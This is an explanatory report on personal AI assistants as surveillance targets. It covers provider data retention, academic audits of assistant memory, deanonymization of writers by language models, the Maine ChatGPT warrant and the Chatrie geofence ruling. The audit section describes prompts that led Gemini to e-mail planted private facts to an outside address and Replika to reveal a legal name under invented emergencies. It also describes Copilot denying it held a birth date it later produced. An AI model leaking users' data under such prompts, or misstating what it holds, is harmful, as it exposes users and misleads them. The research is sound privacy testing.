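# Personal AI assistants as targets for surveillance by states, companies and criminals

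## What personal AI assistants hold and who wants it

A personal AI assistant is a conversational AI system that one person uses repeatedly and that stores or can access information about that person. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. People bring them tax questions, medical results, drafts of difficult letters and quarrels. The model that writes the answers usually runs in a data center, not on the user's phone, so the company behind the assistant (the provider) receives the whole conversation and in most cases stores it.

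ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), up from 900 million in late February, according to CTV News. Gemini had 650 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). That figure is now a year old, and it isn't directly comparable with ChatGPT's because it counts monthly users.

At first an assistant held little beyond what the user typed or uploaded. Providers then added memory, which carries saved facts or past chats between sessions, and connectors, which let an assistant read or act in other services such as e-mail, a calendar or a file store. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, agents that keep working after the user closes the chat. Each one runs on a separate computer in OpenAI's cloud with its own browser, and plugins can link it to over 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to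 Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). On December 2 OpenAI extended Dots to its ChatGPT Plus plan and to Europe. Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager, and OpenAI intends to give them their own e-mail addresses and let them sit in on meetings and take notes, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises uses such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and noticing that a television bought weeks ago now costs $300 less. An agent needs standing access to the user's bills and receipts to do this.

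### The path of one message

Suppose a ChatGPT user types, "I haven't told my husband I've seen a lawyer. If I move out in March, do I still owe the rest of the lease?"

A computer may hold a copy of a user's plans before she sends anything. In August 2026 OpenAI released Computer History, an optional feature that logs clicks, keystrokes and app switches on a Mac and turns them into a memory that ChatGPT can search. It takes no screenshots, unlike the feature it replaced, and it skips private browsing. But the memory files are stored on the disk as unencrypted text, and any program running under the same Mac account could read them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* (2026). OpenAI also processes the raw event files on its servers, though it says it does not keep them there unless the law requires it. The company recommends excluding apps that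 handle health, financial or personal data.

When she sends the message, her device encrypts it with a key it shares with the provider's server, so whoever runs the Wi-Fi or the network in between carries only scrambled text. They can still see that she is connected to ChatGPT, and when. The server decrypts the message because the model needs readable text. OpenAI also logs her internet address, her browser type and the date and time of the request, according to its *Europe privacy policy* (2026). The system may then add saved memories or passages from older chats to the message. If she has connected her mailbox, it may also fetch the lease. OpenAI treats data from connected services as user content, like her prompts and uploaded files.

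The question and the answer then go into the chat log. Providers commonly encrypt such logs at rest, which means the data is scrambled on the disk and the provider holds the key. This protects the log if someone steals a drive, but not against an intruder who has captured an employee's login, or against a court order, since the company can unscramble the log. End-to-end encryption, familiar from messaging apps, is stronger because only the communicating users hold the keys, so the company cannot read their messages. An ordinary cloud assistant cannot offer it in that form because the user is writing to the provider's own model. The alternatives are to run the model on the user's device or inside specially protected hardware in the data center.

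Her message can spread beyond the log. The memory system may condense it into a line such as "is planning to leave her husband in March", which can remain after she deletes the chat if the provider stores memories separately. Engineers keep backups so that a disk failure doesn't erase customers' histories. OpenAI shares personal data with outside firms that provide hosting, cloud services, customer support and safety work. The connected accounts still hold the originals, along with anything the assistant has written there for her, such as a draft to the landlord or a calendar entry for the moving van.

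Companies keep copies made for safety review the longest. OpenAI monitors content on its services for fraud, illegal activity and misuse, and may keep material that led to a ban. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its rules, the company keeps the text for up to two years and its classifiers' scores for up to seven. It keeps data attached to user feedback, such as a thumbs-down, for five years. Google (2025) stored for up to three years any chats that human reviewers had read, separately from the user's account, even if the user deleted the original. This separation protects the user less when the text itself contains a street, an employer and a date. In a May notice, Google (2026) told users that turning off the setting that keeps their activity does not stop it from using their chats to respond and to protect people, with help from human reviewers.

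Deleting a chat works, but slowly and with exceptions. OpenAI removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days unless it needs the chat for legal, security or fraud reasons, or has already removed the user's identity from it and used it for training with the user's permission. A lawsuit can also suspend deletion. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) describes how, in 2025, OpenAI had to keep chats that users had deleted in a separate store under legal hold.

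### How the record differs from a search history, a mailbox or a phone

The same woman would have typed something like "break lease early penalty" into a search engine, and an analyst could only have guessed which of many possible reasons she had. The assistant has the reason, the person she is hiding it from and the month. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI policy site, says people disclose more because a plain conversational box invites them to explain themselves, and they skip precautions such as removing names and account numbers. Its example is "I woke up anxious about my cardiology appointment", which nobody needs to type into a search engine. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* likewise says chatbots invite a kind of disclosure that search engines and social networks often do not.

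A mailbox holds more documents than a chat log, but people write most personal letters with a reader in mind and embellish what they say. They have little reason to do that with a chatbot. A phone is in some respects a richer source because it holds a location trail, photographs and messages from other people, which a chat log alone does not. Connectors are narrowing that gap. Tools linked to e-mail, workplace messaging or a browser may reach private correspondence, browsing history, screenshots and login credentials, according to a talk by Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology. O'Shaughnessy added that providers may also hold inferences about users that the users never stated. Abdalla (2026) summarizes the talk in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, a report of a meeting held by the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies,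 academics and civil society groups.

Those inferences can be wrong, because people also ask questions for friends, write crime fiction, test the assistant and exaggerate. A memory that reads "has a gambling problem" may rest on one question about a brother-in-law. Anyone who assumes the record describes the user's own life will sometimes misjudge them, and a tidy summary makes the error harder to notice.

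### Who wants the record

Police want evidence of motive, planning and timing. American law distinguishes content data (what the user typed or uploaded and what the assistant replied) from non-content data (account details such as name, e-mail address, payment records and login times). Investigators can generally get basic account details with a subpoena, a legal demand for records that usually doesn't need a judge's approval in advance. For content, they generally need a warrant, which a judge issues if there is probable cause, meaning good reason to think the search will turn up evidence of a crime. Non-content data can be damaging by itself because it ties an anonymous account to a name and a bank card. OpenAI also reserves the right to share personal data with authorities without a legal demand if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms, or to protect the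 safety of its users or the public.

Intelligence services look for people with access to secrets and for what might get them to share those secrets, such as debts, resentments or an illness in the family. Users tell assistants about these things, and intelligence services have less need for proof that would stand up in court. Litigants look for narrower evidence, such as an admission or a date that contradicts testimony. In a divorce, one spouse's messages to an assistant could give the other spouse's lawyer either of these.

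The provider already has the record and can use it to train models, tailor answers or sell advertising. On OpenAI's Free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go, past chats can help select ads if the user has that setting on. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Axios that a system that knows more about a person can ask for further private details in a way that feels natural, and that without strong privacy protections the provider will find it hard not to make money from what it knows. Data brokers, which collect personal data from many sources and sell it, would like the same material as labels such as "expecting a child", "short of money" or "shopping for a lawyer".

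Thieves can sell the passwords and identity papers an assistant holds, blackmail the user, or write a fraudulent message that names the user's actual landlord. Assistants also hold company secrets. *When your AI knows you better than anyone* cites a study of 300 tools in which more than 4% of prompts and 20% of uploaded files contained confidential information.

The last group needs no technical skill. A partner may know the phone's passcode. An employer with a ChatGPT business account can have its administrators read what staff have written there, and parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive alerts about serious safety concerns. Bereaved families have read the chats of relatives who died. Almost no spy or advertiser would have any use for the message about March, but it may matter more to a violent husband than anything else on the phone. Better security at the provider's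 data center doesn't protect his wife if she leaves her phone unlocked where he can reach it.

### The incentive as a sum

Whether a seeker bothers to try depends on a calculation that is simple in outline:

expected gain = (people reachable × chance of success × value per person) − cost

The numbers in this example are invented, only to illustrate the calculation. A thief values one person's record at $100. Trying to break into a laptop costs $10 and succeeds one time in twenty. Trying to break into a provider's central store costs $50,000 and succeeds one time in a hundred.

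| Target | People reachable | Chance of success | Value per person | Total cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate laptops | 1,000 | 5% each | $100 | $10,000 | −$5,000 |
| Central store with the same 1,000 people | 1,000 | 1% | $100 | $50,000 | −$49,000 |
| Central store with 10 million people | 10,000,000 | 1% | $100 | $50,000 | $9,950,000 |

On these figures, a central store of people's records becomes profitable to attack above 50,000 people, and one holding a thousand people's records is not worth attacking. Breaking into the store costs the same however many people are in it. A thief who targets laptops pays for them one by one, so a bigger campaign only multiplies the loss.

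The result is sensitive to the cost of reaching a laptop. If bulk malware cuts that cost from $10 to $2, the first row becomes a gain of $3,000, and the campaign is profitable at any scale. Keeping records on users' own machines therefore does not in itself protect them.

The central store in the example is also better defended than the laptops. A provider can pay specialists to watch one system day and night and can fix a flaw for everybody at once, which a thousand laptop owners will not manage. In an attack, each person targeted has a 5% risk of exposure on a laptop and a 1% risk in the store, so an individual can be safer in the store even though it attracts the thief more. However, the store's losses are concentrated in rare, very large breaches. The laptop campaign exposes about fifty people out of a thousand, while an attack on the store has a 99% chance of exposing nobody and a 1%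 chance of exposing ten million people at once. To make that attack unprofitable by defense alone, at $50,000 an attempt, the provider would have to hold the thief to fewer than one success in 20,000 attempts.

Language models also lower the cost of reading the histories. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a security service obtains ten million histories and that one person in 100,000 is of interest to it, or a hundred people in all. Clerks paid $20 an hour who spent ten minutes on each history would need about 1.7 million hours and cost $33 million, or about $330,000 for each person found. If a model reads a history for one cent, the total is $100,000, or $1,000 for each person found. Keyword search has been cheap for decades, but it misses people who do not use the expected words, whereas a model can search by meaning. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of innocent people, the service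 would get about 100,000 of their names along with the hundred it was looking for.

Someone seeking data with a valid legal order is almost certain to succeed, and the expense is mostly lawyers' time. The provider's security makes no difference. The data they can obtain depends on whether the company collected the data, still has them and can tie them to a particular user, as O'Shaughnessy pointed out at the meeting that Abdalla describes. A provider's earlier decisions about retention and product design therefore determine much of what a government can obtain. Participants at the same meeting saw a drawback to keeping less data, because providers also use stored chats to make their models more accurate, personalize answers and catch misuse.

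## What five commercial assistants remembered, showed and failed to delete

Providers publish how long they keep chats. Outsiders can't inspect the servers to check, but they can tell an assistant some invented facts and come back later to see which ones it still has. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika this way in June and July 2026, over about 3,800 sessions and some 400 hours of data collection. The audit used free accounts and a program that typed into the ordinary web pages, because the interfaces that providers offer to programmers lack the memory feature.

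### Planting facts and asking for them back

The researchers made up two people and gave each 83 attributes in 11 categories. Some were harmless, such as a diet or a hobby. Others included a Social Security number, a bankruptcy, heavy drinking and estrangement from parents after coming out.

A correct answer is evidence of memory only if the assistant could not have guessed it. If the invented user were called John and liked pizza, a correct answer would prove little. So the researchers chose rare but plausible values, such as a young adult with an uncommon chronic disease, and used an older language model, GPT-2, to confirm that they were hard to predict. If an assistant produces such a value in a new session, it has almost certainly kept it from an earlier one. The method works less well for gender or marital status, which have so few possible values that the assistant could guess correctly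 by chance.

In the plain version of the test, the invented user wrote messages with typos asking for help with ordinary tasks, such as a lease or a visa application, and mentioned the facts along the way without typing "remember". In the other version, the user pasted in an e-mail or note containing the same facts and a word such as "remember", then asked for a summary or a rewrite.

The researchers then tested each assistant before deleting anything, again after deleting the chats but leaving saved memory on, and once more 48 hours after deleting both. Each time, they checked the memory page if there was one, asked what the assistant remembered in general, and asked about each attribute. They also tried less direct prompts, such as a task that needed the fact or a demand for it within 60 seconds. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged whether each reply contained the planted value, and its judgments matched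 human labels on 99% of a 500-reply sample.

### What the assistants kept and what they showed

The table covers the stage when the chats were gone but saved memory was still on. It converts the audit's percentages into counts out of 83. Replika's last two figures are derived from the averages for all five assistants.

| Assistant | Listed on the memory page | Recovered by asking about each attribute | Found by any method | Found by any method after pasted text |
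|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 59 | 67 | 70 |
| Gemini | 0 | 25 | 28 | 37 |
| Copilot | 0 | 29 | 33 | 54 |
| Claude | 21 | 21 | 26 | 39 |
| Replika | 32 | 40 | 49 | 39 |

ChatGPT kept 67 facts without being asked, including every financial fact and 91% of the health facts. Claude kept the fewest, but it also kept every financial fact.

On average, the assistants' memory pages listed 17 of the audit's 83 attributes, while direct questions recovered 35, so the pages left out about half of what the assistants could produce. The abstract's figure for this shortfall, "around 20% on average", is the gap of 21.2 percentage points measured against all 83 attributes, not the share of the record that users could see or the share that was hidden. The gap varied widely between products. Claude's page listed as many attributes as direct questions recovered, while Gemini and Copilot showed users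 nothing. Asking ChatGPT in general terms what it remembered also gave an incomplete answer, with only 26 attributes.

Jarin and colleagues conclude that the assistants hold internal memories that users cannot see. That is plausible, but nobody outside the provider can tell a hidden memory from a chat that the user deleted and the provider hasn't yet erased.

An assistant can also hold personal data that it says it doesn't have. When asked directly, Copilot said it had no birth date for the user, but it gave the date in response to a differently worded prompt. With all its records in place, Replika never gave the user's legal name when asked directly, but gave it 75% of the time when the prompt used time pressure or an invented emergency. Anyone with access to the user's unlocked phone can try such prompts.

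Four of the five assistants kept more when the user pasted in text. Copilot's count rose from 33 to 54. Claude kept no identifiers from plain conversation but kept half of them from pasted text, including phone numbers and legal names. The pasted text contained the word "remember", but the user had asked only for help with the text. Attackers exploit the same confusion between content and the user's instructions when they plant instructions in a web page or an e-mail.

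Gemini was the only assistant that would send e-mail by itself during the tests. With both chats and memory in place, the researchers used prompts to get it to write to an outside address, and counted a leak when the message contained a planted fact that nobody had mentioned in that session. This happened in 31.9% of attempts, and 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once, including a home address, a mother's maiden name, an immigration status and a miscarriage. Only 10% of the identifiers, such as passport numbers, leaked. Users cannot delete such messages from the recipient's inbox. The researchers were trying to draw the facts out, so the 31.9% rate does not estimate how often Gemini leaks in everyday use.

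### After deletion

The next table gives the share of direct questions that produced the planted value, before and after the researchers emptied the saved memory. The chats were already gone in both cases. These rates look low compared with the counts above because an attribute counted as kept if it came up even once, whereas the rate includes every attempt. Replika's "before" figures are again calculated from the averages.

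| Assistant | Plain conversation, before | Plain conversation, after | Pasted text, before | Pasted text, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 26.7% | 45.5% | 28.3% |
| Gemini | 10.3% | 0.0% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Copilot | 24.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% | 1.9% |
| Claude | 10.1% | 0.6% | 19.4% | 5.0% |
| Replika | about 26% | 13.4% | about 21% | 17.8% |

Jarin and colleagues write that complete deletion reduces leakage substantially. That fits Claude much better than ChatGPT, for which deletion reduced recall by only about a quarter when the facts came from plain conversations. Lucky guesses can't explain what remained, since ChatGPT still brought up the user's ulcerative colitis, the approval of a work visa and the break with the parents. For Copilot, deletion did almost nothing after plain conversations but worked nearly completely after pasted text, and there is no obvious reason why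 the source of a fact should matter so much. The test used only two invented people, so a late deletion on one account could produce that difference.

The 48-hour wait is the audit's weakest point. A fact that resurfaces on the second day may still be within OpenAI's 30-day limit for removing deleted chats, so the audit shows that deletion is not immediate but not whether the fact would be gone on day 31. Gemini's option to delete all memories was unavailable during the tests, so the researchers could only clear its chats. The results come from free accounts in one summer. The prompts were fairly simple, and a more determined questioner might have recovered more.

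### What real users' memories contain

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 real ChatGPT users, who had obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it. Most lived in the United States or Europe. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the entries without being asked. Personal data appeared in 28% of the entries, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. ChatGPT had saved health information about 35% of the participants, although OpenAI says in its documentation that ChatGPT is trained not to save such details unless asked.

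The 96% comes from a search of users' messages for words like "remember" and "save". It counts entries saved without such a command, and some of those users may have been glad to have the fact saved. The 28% is rougher because GPT-4o did the labeling, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on what counted as personal data. The entries were mostly accurate. A model classified 77% as restating or paraphrasing what the user had written and 9% as having weak or no support. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana.

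Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost the same share of unrequested entries, 95.4% of 7,051, among ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their paper is mainly about health. They used a model to classify 179,057 conversations from 1,057 people, and it found personal health data in 21.3% of the conversations.

That number needs discounting, because its largest group is people who gave their age, sex or job as background to a question, and the next largest concerns diet, exercise and sleep. The model was also told to treat any symptom as the user's own unless the user said otherwise, so if a woman asked about her brother's rash without mentioning him, it counted the rash as hers. The 6,532 conversations (3.6%) that the model rated as high or extreme risk are more informative. They named a hospital or doctor, gave a patient number, or dealt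 with matters such as HIV, mental illness or drug use.

The figures for saved memories conflict. The model found health disclosures in 41% of the entries but scored 82% of all entries as containing no personal health data, so at most 18% could contain any. The lower figure is safer to use. The paper's examples also show that saving can change the meaning of what a user said. A question about a passing cough, for instance, may become a note that the user has a persistent cough.

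Checks of this kind are getting harder. Zaman and Hoque report that in September 2026 OpenAI replaced the list of entries with a "Memory Summary" that does not show individual entries by default. Users can switch back to the old list, but the researchers no longer found memory entries in the data users can export.

### Working out who wrote a text

Someone who has the chats doesn't need the memory page to learn about the user. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) studied the same donated histories and found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. They then removed every message that a model had flagged for stating the user's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, and asked Llama 3.3, a model anyone can download, to infer three things from the rest. They scored the guesses with F1, which penalizes both misses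 and false alarms and reaches 1 when every answer is right.

| Attribute | Llama's score | Score for always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Age bracket | 0.51 | 0.23 |

When the model correctly inferred a user's country or gender, it usually needed only the first 5% of the history. Country was easy to infer because Brazilians, for example, mostly write in Portuguese, and the filter did not look for mentions of a local currency. The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It identified only half of the women as women, and it misclassified many Pakistanis who wrote fluent English about technology as American or British. It placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. An investigator who used such a profile to narrow a list of suspects could easily rule out the right person.

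The researchers also had search and video histories for 212 of the Indian users. Chats were better for inferring age, education and voting preference, while searches were better for religion and income. No source beat the next best by a large margin. A chat history seems to be about as revealing as a search history for demographic traits like these.

Identifying a text's author is harder than guessing the author's gender, and it matters most when chats have been stripped of account details before being shared or sold. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted unpublished drafts into Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who had written them. Claude named her, even from writing she did at school age, according to The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) adds that snippets of 150 words were enough,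 and that Claude also recognized a passage by the writer Tom Chivers, though it came from a 2019 book and may have been in the model's training data. Claude could not identify people who had never published under their own names.

A much less prominent blogger repeated the test in *claude knows who you are*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Claude identified the blogger from the standing instructions they had written for their assistant, even after they had removed their location and most recognizable preferences. Providers store these instructions. In a larger experiment, *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), leading models named many authors from a single text without web access or a list of candidates. Rewriting the text with an AI hid the authors only partly, because the subject matter still pointed to them.

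A model with web access can also search for the person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on 338 Hacker News users who had linked their LinkedIn pages. After direct identifiers were removed, the agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, at $1 to $4 per person. These users were not hiding their identities, so the result overstates the danger to people who are. A test closer to an assistant's log used 33 partly redacted interviews that an AI had conducted with scientists for Anthropic. The agent appeared to identify nine of the scientists and named two other people who did not fit.

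To test models against known answers, Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best models named 47 to 48% of them. Wen and Li then used standard software to mask names, places and organizations in a sample of 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of the sample, because a job described together with a project and a span of years can identify someone as well as a name can.

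They also searched all 1,250 real interviews in the Anthropic collection and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Some of the difference is due to the smaller model they used for that search. Much of the rest is probably because everyone in the generated set had a public page for the model to find, while most people who talk to an assistant about a lease or a rash do not.

### What deletion changes for someone who gets in

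A thief who copied all of a provider's stored data would rarely need these techniques to identify the users, because each account carries a name or an e-mail address. The thief would learn what each user wants and worries about, and often something about their health and money, but some of the information would be false.

How much deletion protects a user depends on how the intruder gets in. A partner with the user's unlocked phone has much the same access as the auditors and can open the memory page or ask the assistant. Deleting the chats is not enough to stop that, because ChatGPT could still produce 67 of the 83 planted facts afterwards. Emptying the saved memory as well removes nearly everything on Claude, but considerably less on ChatGPT for the first two days. The audit could not test what someone who copied the provider's database would find. A fact that the assistant no longer repeats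 may still exist in a backup, in a safety-review file or under a court's preservation order.

Most people don't want to delete everything, and the controls work poorly for them. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 cases from 146 people who wished an assistant would forget something they had told it. Such a user can turn memory off or search for the entry afterwards. A temporary chat keeps a fact out of memory, but the user has to choose it before starting the conversation.

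A user who deletes only the sensitive messages leaves roughly the kind of record from which Zaman and Garimella inferred country and gender. The woman who asked about her lease could delete the saved line about March and every chat that mentions the lawyer. Her other questions, about her job, her town and her family, might still be enough to identify her. But once the deletion had gone through, a reader would no longer find a direct statement that she was planning to leave.

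## The Maine warrant: finding a ChatGPT user from two prompts

Since 2019 Homeland Security Investigations, a unit of the US Department of Homeland Security, had been trying to identify a person who ran or moderated at least 15 child abuse forums on the dark web. The forums had at least 300,000 users, according to heise online's *Precedent*, and ran on Tor, a network that hides its users' internet addresses. While chatting with an undercover agent on one of the sites, the suspect mentioned using ChatGPT and quoted some of the results. One prompt was "What would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek?" In another exchange, about a 200,000-word poem, ChatGPT replied with a sample in the style of Donald Trump about his love for the song "Y.M.C.A.", according to Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts*.

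Neither exchange had anything to do with the crimes, but OpenAI could link both to an account. In September 2025 federal prosecutors obtained a warrant that described the account by what its user had typed and what ChatGPT had replied. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a legal briefing for Congress, prosecutors dated the Sherlock Holmes prompt to about April 18, 2025, and required OpenAI to disclose the user's names, account credentials, session histories, internet addresses and other identifying information for that month. Forbes, which found the warrant after a court in Maine unsealed it, reported that it also sought the user's other conversations and payment data. Brewster (2025), in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*, called it the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data,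 though earlier ones may still be under seal.

OpenAI responded with an Excel spreadsheet whose contents are not public. The suspect had also given the agent identifying details in conversation. He said that he had lived in Germany for seven years, that his father had served in Afghanistan, and that he was too overweight for the military to hire him. Military recruiters told investigators about an applicant who had been over the weight limit at a first interview in June or July 2025. Agents concluded that the suspect was a 36-year-old man who had worked at Ramstein Air Base in Germany, and prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to promote and distribute abuse material.

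Accounts differ on how much OpenAI's data mattered. The request must have covered identifying information, because the terms listed by the Congressional Research Service include names and internet addresses, and the affidavit supporting the warrant stated that investigators had only a username. Gizmodo nevertheless reports that the department did not ask for identifying information because it believed it already knew who the man was. Heise online also concludes that the department did not need OpenAI's data in the end. The spreadsheet may have confirmed the identification, or added nothing.

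### Why the warrant pointed to one account

Police usually start with a suspect and look for evidence, but in a reverse search they start with an act, such as typing a certain phrase, and ask a company who did it. Such searches can cover many innocent people, but Pfefferkorn, in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, judged this one properly limited. It covered whichever account had entered one specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy replies, and the affidavit gave ample reason to connect that account's owner to the abuse sites.

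The replies made the request precise because ChatGPT chooses its words partly at random, so two people who send the same question usually get different answers. Many Star Trek fans might have asked about Sherlock Holmes and Q, but probably only one account held that text about the Village People. Anyone who posts a chatbot's long answer word for word under a pseudonym therefore gives investigators a possible way to find the account, if the company still has the original and can search for it.

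A warrant based on a prompt alone would be much less precise. Pfefferkorn compares it to a demand for everyone who searched Google for a street address, which might catch an arsonist but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when the Maine warrant became public. If one in 100,000 of them (an invented rate) had asked that month how long fingerprints last on glass, OpenAI would have to hand over 8,000 accounts, most of them belonging to students, crime writers and curious people.

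A search for phones near a building can return only the people who were there, but a search for a phrase in chatbot prompts could return any number of users unless police add a date or a town. Police might also ask for prompts with a particular meaning instead of exact words, and a language model could then search for every wording of the question.

OpenAI (2026) requires governments to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". Pfefferkorn argues that a warrant for a list of everyone who typed a particular prompt would violate this rule. The policy doesn't address such warrants directly, though, and a company's own policy doesn't exempt it from a valid court order.

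### What police need to get a chat log

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 sets the rules for compelling American companies to disclose customers' stored data. Congress worried that material on someone else's computer might have no constitutional protection. Police generally need a warrant for content, although the act's text still lets officials obtain some of it with a subpoena or a lesser court order if they notify the customer. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that this was not enough for e-mail, and technology companies commonly insist on a warrant.

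The act's drafters had e-mail and rented computer storage in mind, so it is not entirely clear how the act applies to a question typed to a machine. Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, cites the surveillance-law specialists Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, who argue from the legislative history that a prompt counts as the contents of an electronic communication even if no second person receives it. Pfefferkorn adds that for more than 20 years courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication, although the recipient is a computer. Courts have also treated search queries and entries in web forms as content. It would be odd to protect a short search query but not a long question to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's reply should also count as content, because it reveals what the question was about.

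The federal government seems to accept this. In the Maine affidavit, the agent cited the sections of the act that cover stored communications. Pfefferkorn treats the citation as a concession, but acknowledges that the agent may have copied it from a template for e-mail warrants. The FBI also used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok, the assistant made by xAI. But no appeals court has settled the question, and Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, a law firm's account of a conference panel, warns that the act's outdated definitions could lead a judge to decide otherwise. A defendant also can't have evidence thrown out merely because police broke this statute, and would have to show that they violated the Constitution.

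While they seek a warrant, police can send a company a preservation request without a judge's approval. The company must then keep a copy of the data for 90 days, and police can renew the request for another 90. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days, so a request that arrives in time can save a conversation the user thinks is gone. Under its policy, OpenAI may tell the user about the request but doesn't have to.

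OpenAI may disclose data without a legal order if it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious physical injury. An agency making such an emergency request has to explain why it has no time to get a warrant and how the data would avert the danger. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one.

### Chatrie v. United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. It applies when the government intrudes on someone's property, or on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. In 1976 the Supreme Court decided that a bank customer had no such expectation in checks and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given them to the bank. Three years later it said the same of the numbers a person dials on a telephone. This is called the third-party doctrine. Taken literally,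 it would remove constitutional protection from every chat on OpenAI's servers.

The Supreme Court made an exception in *Carpenter* (2018), where police had obtained records of a suspect's movements from phone companies without a warrant. It decided that the old rule did not apply because the records were so revealing and carrying a phone was so necessary to modern life. On June 29, 2026, the Court extended that reasoning to a reverse search in *Chatrie v. United States*.

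In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000, and police ran out of leads. Security footage appeared to show him on a cell phone, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to search its records for phones that were in a given area at a given time. For users who had turned on its Location History feature, Google recorded a location about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. It first gave police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union during one hour. Police chose nine and received two hours of their movements, both inside and outside that radius. They then chose three and received their names. One was Okello Chatrie, who later pleaded guilty.

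Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices that police had conducted a search. Location History was more precise than the records in *Carpenter*, and it let police look back at anyone's movements. Users also had a stronger claim to it as their own, because they consulted and edited it like a journal. Kagan compared it to e-mails, documents, photographs and calendars, which users reasonably regard as theirs even when Google stores them.

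The government argued that two hours of data revealed too little to count as a search. Kagan replied that whether something is a search doesn't depend on how much it turns up, and that the wiretap in a 1967 case had produced only 18 minutes of recordings. A two-hour limit is also less of a restriction when officials can choose the two hours afterwards from a record of everything.

On the third-party doctrine, the government pointed out that Chatrie had chosen to turn the feature on. Kagan answered that Google had repeatedly prompted people to do so, sometimes warning that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise, and had not explained how closely it would track them. Almost everything on a smartphone requires a similar choice, and people do not give up their protection, in Kagan's words, "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

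Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result, making the vote 6–3, but would have discarded both the third-party doctrine and the reasonable-expectations test. He reasoned instead that the data were among Chatrie's "papers" or "effects", which the amendment protects by name.

NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) summarizes the main dissent, which Justice Samuel Alito wrote and Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett joined in part. Alito thought the Court should not have taken the case, because Google had since moved the data to users' own devices and because the ruling would not help Chatrie. Courts generally admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant later found invalid. On the main question, Alito would have applied the third-party doctrine. The data covered a short time around a public place, and Chatrie had opted in. Barrett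 thought the Court could hear the case but agreed that Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the data.

The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the appeals court. A valid warrant needs probable cause and must describe the search precisely enough that officers cannot search whatever they like (the "particularity" requirement). Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Sonia Sotomayor would have ruled the second and third steps unlawful because police, not a judge, chose whose data to examine more closely. Jackson noted that police had first asked for more data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Even the data for the shorter list showed trips to homes, a school and a hospital.

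### How the ruling might apply to prompts

Before *Chatrie*, the digital rights group EFF was already arguing that the Fourth Amendment protects chats just as it protects letters and e-mails. But the law was unsettled, and in May 2026 the Congressional Research Service could find no federal court that had decided the question.

*Chatrie* makes EFF's position much stronger. *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* (Laperruque and Ringrose, 2026) draws a two-part test from the decision: whether the data are highly sensitive, and whether the user shared them for the company's own use. Chat logs easily meet the first part, since they often contain people's reasons as well as their actions. Gorsuch's approach also seems to favor the user, since a chat log resembles private papers more than a list of coordinates does.

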